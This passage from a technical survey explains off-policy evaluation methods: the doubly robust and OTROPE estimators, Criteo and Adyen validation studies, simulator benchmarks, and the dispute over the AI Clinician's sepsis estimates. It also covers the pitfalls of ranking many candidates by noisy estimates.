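The researchers created a population with an average outcome of 210 and hid about half of the outcomes, much as a log lacks grades for outputs the old system did not give. An analyst had to fit one model to predict the outcomes and another to estimate each record's propensity, which here is the chance that its outcome is visible. To make both models wrong, the researchers gave the analyst distorted versions of the four variables that determined outcomes and propensities. The wrong models still seemed to fit well. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation, and each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9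 with those of its correct counterpart.

The table shows the typical error (root mean squared) over 1,000 samples of 1,000 records:

| What is right | Predictions only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Only the propensities | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Only the predictions | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| Neither | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The results in the first three rows are as promised. In the last row, a few records had estimated propensities close to zero, so their prediction errors received enormous weights. The larger sample increased the error, which was only 12.96 with 200 records. Errors were also large outside the rare extreme cases, with a median of 5.32, compared with 1.15 for predictions alone.

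Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights improved the estimate. Kang and Schafer say that their example does not represent every missing-data problem. The example's outcome model also predicted unusually well, which favours the method that relies on predictions alone. The result is most relevant when an analyst has to estimate a log's propensities afterwards.

The doubly robust estimate can be badly wrong when overlap is weak, even if the propensities are correct. Xiang and colleagues simulated logs of 1,000 graded outputs from an old policy, using exact weights and a poor prediction model, and moved the new policy further from the old one in steps. At a shift of 2, the estimate had an average error of 6.4, and the errors had a standard deviation of 16.3 because a few huge weights sometimes dominated. At a shift of 4, the weights averaged less than 0.001 in at least 95% of the simulated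 logs, so the correction nearly vanished. The true value was about 9.9 and the predictions averaged about zero, so the estimate was off by nearly 9.9.

In the Arena benchmark, the best doubly robust method ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, against 94.4% for the direct method. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the log contributed noise instead of information. But the design of the test may have guaranteed a near-tie. The doubly robust correction used differences between two versions of the calibration curve, fitted to nearly the same data, instead of differences between predictions and reference grades. These differences are tiny, so with stabilised weights the correction could hardly change the estimate. The benchmark gives no reason to prefer the doubly robust method, but it is a weak test of what real reference grades could add.

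### Reweighting by meaning

Xiang and colleagues propose replacing importance weights with weights based on similarity of meaning. Their method, OTROPE, needs no output probabilities. It works as follows:

1. A judge predicts a grade for every old reply, which also has a human grade, and for every new reply, which doesn't.
2. An embedding model converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
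3. The software measures the distance between every old reply and every new one.
4. It chooses weights for the old replies that make them resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by *optimal transport*, the least total distance over which weight must move to turn one collection into the other.
5. It adds the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old replies to the average predicted grade of the new ones.

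In symbols,

OTROPE = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ), where the weights wᵢ are at least 0 and sum to 1

Without the smoothing that speeds up the calculation, step 4 simply assigns each new reply's share of the weight to the nearest old reply. In the chatbot example, the long answers in the log would get 90% of the weight. The judge overrates short answers by 0.05 and long ones by 0.15, so the correction is −0.14 and the estimate is 0.78. Because the weights sum to 1, the correction always lies between the smallest and largest errors in the log, and can't vanish or explode in the way that the doubly robust one does.

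The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that every kind of new reply has old replies near it in the embedding space, which is a weaker requirement than overlap in exact wording. The second is that the judge makes similar errors on replies with similar embeddings. This can fail for mathematics or code, where changing one digit may make a right answer wrong but barely change the embedding. If the judge's predictions are accurate everywhere, the estimate is right even when these assumptions fail.

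Xiang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound can shrink very slowly as human grades are added. One part of it is proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of human grades and d is the effective number of dimensions in which the replies vary. They estimate d at about 24 for Chatbot Arena, so halving that part of the bound would take about 17 million times as many human grades. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

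They tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score replies. The quantity to estimate was how often people preferred the target's replies to those of other models. Five small language models acted as judges, and a small network combined their verdicts. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten runs with 1,400 to 1,600 human grades for older or weaker models:

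| Method | RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RewardBench 2, Claude and human replies | Arena, GPT-4 | Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | 0.139 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Doubly robust | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| OTROPE | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| One large judge (DeepSeek-V3.1), uncorrected | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

All three corrections beat the large uncorrected judge, and OTROPE had the lowest error throughout. On RewardBench 2, though, an error of 0.07 to 0.10 is too large for choosing between two similar models. The first assumption was doubtful there, because 94% of the new replies were more than twice as far from the nearest old reply as from the nearest new one, compared with none on Arena. OTROPE's errors on RewardBench 2 also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.077.

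OTROPE's advantage depended on the embedding. Compressing the embeddings to 64 numbers instead of 128 raised its error for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076, barely better than PPI's 0.080. With a simple embedding based on word counts, OTROPE tied with the doubly robust estimator in one of four comparisons and had a higher error in another (0.114 versus 0.105). PPI also did slightly better than OTROPE in a simulation where the new policy's outputs had the same average as the old one's but a different spread.

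In the simulation with increasing shifts between the old and new outputs, OTROPE's average error was 1.0 at a shift of 2 and 4.6 at a shift of 4, compared with 6.4 and 9.9 for the doubly robust estimator. The researchers had given OTROPE an embedding made of exactly the quantities that determined the grade, which a team working with real text would not know. Even with that help, its error at a shift of 4 was nearly half of the true value. When the old and new outputs are that far apart, a team would do better to collect reference grades for the new system's own outputs.

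## How well have offline estimates matched live results?

Researchers have compared off-policy estimates with known properties of a log, with true values from simulators, and with the results of live experiments. The estimates range from close to misleading, depending on the estimator, the amount of data and how much the new system differs from the old one.

### An advertising test-bed

Criteo, an online advertising company, fills banners with one to six products. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues released a log of 103 million of these banners. The logging policy picked products at random, favoring promising ones, and the log includes the probability of each choice. To save space, the researchers kept only a tenth of the banners that nobody clicked, and their software corrects for the missing ones.

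The log has no live results for other policies, so the researchers checked whether the weights averaged 1. They moved the target policy in steps from Criteo's own system to one that chose products uniformly at random. The table shows the results for the fully random policy, with click rates per 10,000 banners:

| Products in banner | Average weight (99% interval) | Logging policy's click rate | Random policy, IPS | Random policy, SNIPS |
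|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 (±0.01) | 53.6 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 (±0.09) | 64.3 | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 0.37 (±0.12) | 126.0 | 58.6 | 157.3 |

For five products, IPS puts the click rate of random choice at less than half of the logging policy's, while SNIPS puts it 25% above the logging policy's. Random products are unlikely to beat Criteo's own choices. The estimates disagree because SNIPS divides by the average weight, which was 0.37. That average was far too low because the logging policy was so unlikely to show some five-product banners, with recorded propensities as low as one in two trillion, that even tens of millions of records contained too few of them.

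The intervals were unreliable too, since all three excluded 1. Lefortier and colleagues therefore used only the one-product banners to compare learning methods. Even for those banners, the interval just missed 1, possibly because the recorded probabilities were slightly wrong or the interval was too narrow.

### Simulators with known answers

In a simulator, researchers can run the target policy as often as they like to measure its true value. Voloshin, Le and colleagues introduced the Caltech benchmark in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The benchmark tests 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small grids to a video game. The researchers ran each target policy 10,000 times to measure its true value.

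No estimator was consistently best. The most successful one was within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. It combines *fitted Q evaluation*, a direct method that learns to predict the total future grade from each situation, with a doubly robust correction for part of each run. Fitted Q evaluation alone came second, at 24%.

| Condition | What worked better |
|---|---|
| Long runs | Weighting by how often each situation arises, instead of multiplying the weights of all actions |
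| Very different policies | Direct methods, which lost less accuracy than weighting |
| Few records and unknown propensities | Direct methods, in complex environments |
| Few records and an unpredictable environment | Direct methods, which often beat their doubly robust versions |
| A prediction model that lacks important information | Methods that add a weighted correction |

Voloshin and colleagues also tested whether longer runs or a larger difference between policies harmed the estimates more, keeping the largest possible weight for a whole run the same in both cases. Longer runs made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a larger difference at each step made them about 100 times less accurate. In the video game, where runs lasted 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged grades.

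These tests are easier than most real applications because every target policy had support in the log and no hidden factor influenced the logged actions. A team working with a real log also can't see which estimator came closest to the truth. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) propose choosing the estimator and its settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing.

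### Comparisons with live experiments

In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) used 39 past A/B tests from Criteo. These live experiments randomly assign users or page views to an old or a new system. For each test, they used only the old system's records to estimate how much the new system would change a click-based measure, then compared this estimate with the change in the live test.

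They left out IPS and SNIPS with uncapped weights, because the intervals would have been too wide to support any decision. Capping created its own problem. In one test, the variance was acceptable only with a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias would have required a cap above 10²³. They settled on 100 and compared four ways of making up for the lost weight:

| Estimator, with weights capped at 100 | Correlation with the live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
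|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| SNIPS | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| SNIPS within groups of similar cases | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Weights rescaled separately for each case | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Capping makes IPS too low, as in the chatbot example, and SNIPS corrects this only if the removed part would have performed like the rest. Gilotte and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Suppose registered customers make up 10% of traffic and a new system raises their average value from 10 to 12, while the other 90% stay at 1. The overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the registered customers' weight and none of the others', SNIPS returns 1.8, which is below the original 1.9, so the improvement looks like a loss. Rescaling within each group of customers gives the correct 2.1.

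Even the best estimator was wrong about nearly half of the improvements it predicted. Random variation in the live results accounts for some of the mismatch, since it would keep even a perfect estimator's correlation below 1. The 39 tests include only systems that engineers thought worth testing, so they provide little evidence about how well the estimates would detect a very bad system.

*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports closer agreement. Adyen processes card payments, and its system adjusts details of a payment request to make the bank more likely to approve it. Over a year of A/B tests, IPS and SNIPS estimates correlated above 0.8 with the live results every week. The log came from traffic where the system explored at random, so Egg could calculate the propensities. The weights were large because the exploring policy was very different from the candidates,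 but most of the variance disappeared after about a million transactions.

The direct method's estimates correlated negatively with the live results, and the doubly robust estimates had almost no correlation with them. Egg suggests that the model predicting payment outcomes was poor. That would explain the direct method's failure, but correct weights should remove the model's average error from the doubly robust estimate. Capped weights, a noisy correction or a calculation error could each explain why the doubly robust estimator still did badly.

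Adyen's 0.8 is not directly comparable with Criteo's 0.49. Gilotte and colleagues correlated the differences between two systems, which are often small, whereas Egg describes correlating the estimates with the live metric. Egg also doesn't report the number of tests or the size of the errors. The size matters because estimates that were always ten points too high could still have a perfect correlation. Guha and Pathak (2025) made a smaller comparison in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments*. They correctly predicted the direction of change in three A/B tests at the travel company Expedia, which guessing would do one time in eight.

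Published comparisons probably give too favourable a picture, because companies have little reason to publicise estimates that failed. With few tests, a weak method can look strong by chance. If the true correlation between offline estimates and live results were 0.3, a company with 15 A/B tests would have about a 9% chance of measuring a correlation above 0.6. If only such companies published, readers would conclude that the method works well. Some new estimators have no published live comparison. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on synthetic and benchmark data in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*.

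OpenAI's replay study compared forecasts for language models with live results, but it generated new replies instead of reweighting old ones. The Arena and Wordle experiments used importance weights, but their reference values came from a judge model and a game score.

Off-policy methods can also make a live experiment more precise. Suppose a new chatbot gives long answers 20% of the time instead of 10%, which raises its average grade from 0.62 to 0.64. With 1,000 graded answers from each version, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.022, larger than the difference itself. But if the versions differ only in how often they give long answers, the team can pool the grades from both versions to estimate the average for each length. Multiplying the gap between those two averages by the 0.10 increase in the share of long answers gives the same expected difference, with a standard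 error of 0.003. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) develops weighted estimators that use this kind of similarity and return the ordinary comparison when the systems have no useful overlap.

### The sepsis dispute

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used hospital records to train a system that recommends doses of both every four hours. They built 500 versions from one hospital's data, chose the one with the best off-policy estimate, and evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to other intensive care units.

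The evaluation used SNIPS on whole courses of treatment, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100. The median estimate was 84.5 for the system and 56.9 for the doctors. The system's score implies a mortality of about 8%, or less if the score discounts later outcomes. Actual hospital mortality in that database was 16.4%, so the estimate implied that the system could halve deaths.

Earlier in 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, had shown that such an estimate can rest on very little data. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician also worked on the paper. The team trained a similar system on the same hospital's data and tested it on 3,855 patients. The system always recommended one treatment for a given condition, so a patient's record had a weight of zero unless the doctors had chosen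 the recommended treatment every time.

| Policy | Patients with a weight above zero | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| The trained system | 25 | 3.7 |
| The doctors' most common choice in each condition | 167 | 6 |
| All patients in the test | 3,855 | 13 |

The effective sample size (ESS) could therefore be at most 25. Even if those 25 patients had equal weights, an estimated mortality of 21% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. The patients were also unusual, with stays less than a third as long as the average. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment had this problem, because few patients receive the most common treatment at every step.

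One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above the doctors and the trained system. Only patients who received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill. A direct method based on a simulated patient gave the trained system a value of about 70, although with the discounting in that study, a policy under which every patient survived an average-length stay would score only about 50.

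As further evidence for the system, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap between the actual dose and almost any small recommended dose.

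Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They also used one patient's record to question the recommended doses.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small subset of patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and that one patient proves nothing. They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias affected their system. They argued that this bias would have led the system to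 recommend no drugs, but it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

That argument rules out only one form of the bias. The estimate for the AI Clinician still came from patients whose doctors agreed with it, and those patients could have been healthier in ways that the records didn't capture. Komorowski and colleagues also noted that in over two thirds of conditions, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at least 5% of the time. This shows that the data cover single decisions, but not that enough patients were treated as recommended for a whole stay. With a 5% chance of agreement at each step, only one patient in 8,000 would receive the recommended treatment three steps in a row.

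Their reply also reports that their patient simulation predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' own policy, compared with an actual figure of 22.5%. The simulation was therefore accurate for the policy that produced the data, but this is not evidence that it was accurate for a different one.

Neither side had results from patients treated on the system's advice, so its true value remained unknown. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective trials. The dispute did show that the estimator could give a high score to a policy no doctor would accept. For this reason, a later study of sepsis treatment, *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, did not rely on off-policy estimates.

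### Discarding, ranking and stating a level

A team can use an estimate to discard bad candidates, to rank the promising ones, or to state how well a system will perform. These uses need very different accuracy. Suppose the current chatbot's value is 0.62 and the estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors:

| Use | Chance of success, standard error 0.10 | Chance of success, standard error 0.02 |
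|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a candidate worth 0.40 is worse than the current system | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Rank a candidate worth 0.78 above one worth 0.74 | 61% | 92% |
| State a candidate's value to within 0.02 | 16% | 68% |

A bias shared by all candidates doesn't change their ranking, but it can make the estimated values useless. If every candidate's estimate were 0.10 too high on average, with a standard error of 0.02, the estimates would almost never fall within 0.02 of the true values.

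Criteo and Adyen use off-policy estimates to decide what to test live, so they can tolerate many errors. Gilotte and colleagues and Egg both argue that wrongly rejecting a good candidate is the worse mistake, because a bad candidate that passes will fail its live test, but nobody will test a good one that was rejected. With a standard error of 0.10, a team that rejected every candidate with an estimate below 0.62 would reject 34% of those whose true value is 0.66. Rejecting only estimates below 0.42 would reject fewer than 1% of them, but would let through 42% of the candidates whose true value is 0.40.

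Filtering works only if bad candidates tend to receive low estimates. The sepsis estimates did not meet this condition, because the policy of never treating patients received the highest estimate. A false positive is also far more harmful in medicine than in advertising, because the next stage is a trial on patients.

### Picking the best of many estimates

When a team reports the highest of several estimates, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each one is unbiased on its own. Suppose ten candidates are all worth 0.62, the same as the current system, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates will average 0.70. With 100 candidates the average rises to 0.75, and with 500 to 0.77. The bias is smaller when candidates resemble each other, because their estimates share many of the same errors.

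Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate also favours those with noisy estimates, which are usually the ones furthest from the logging policy. Suppose one candidate has a true value of 0.66 and an estimate with a standard error of 0.02, while ten others have true values of 0.60 and standard errors of 0.10. One of the ten worse candidates will have the highest estimate about 95% of the time. Lefortier and colleagues call this "over-fitting to the variance", and their software reports a standard error with every estimate to discourage it.

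One remedy is to rank candidates by the lower end of their confidence intervals. If the team subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, one of the worse candidates wins only about 14% of the time. But this depends on the standard errors being correct, and they can be much too small when overlap is weak, as they were in the Criteo log.

The team can also choose a candidate with one part of the log and estimate its value with another, so that the luck that helped the candidate win does not affect the reported value. Komorowski and colleagues took both precautions. They chose among their 500 versions by the lower confidence limit and evaluated the winner on a separate database. This protected their estimate from selection bias but not from confounding, because doctors in the second database also based treatment on how ill their patients were.
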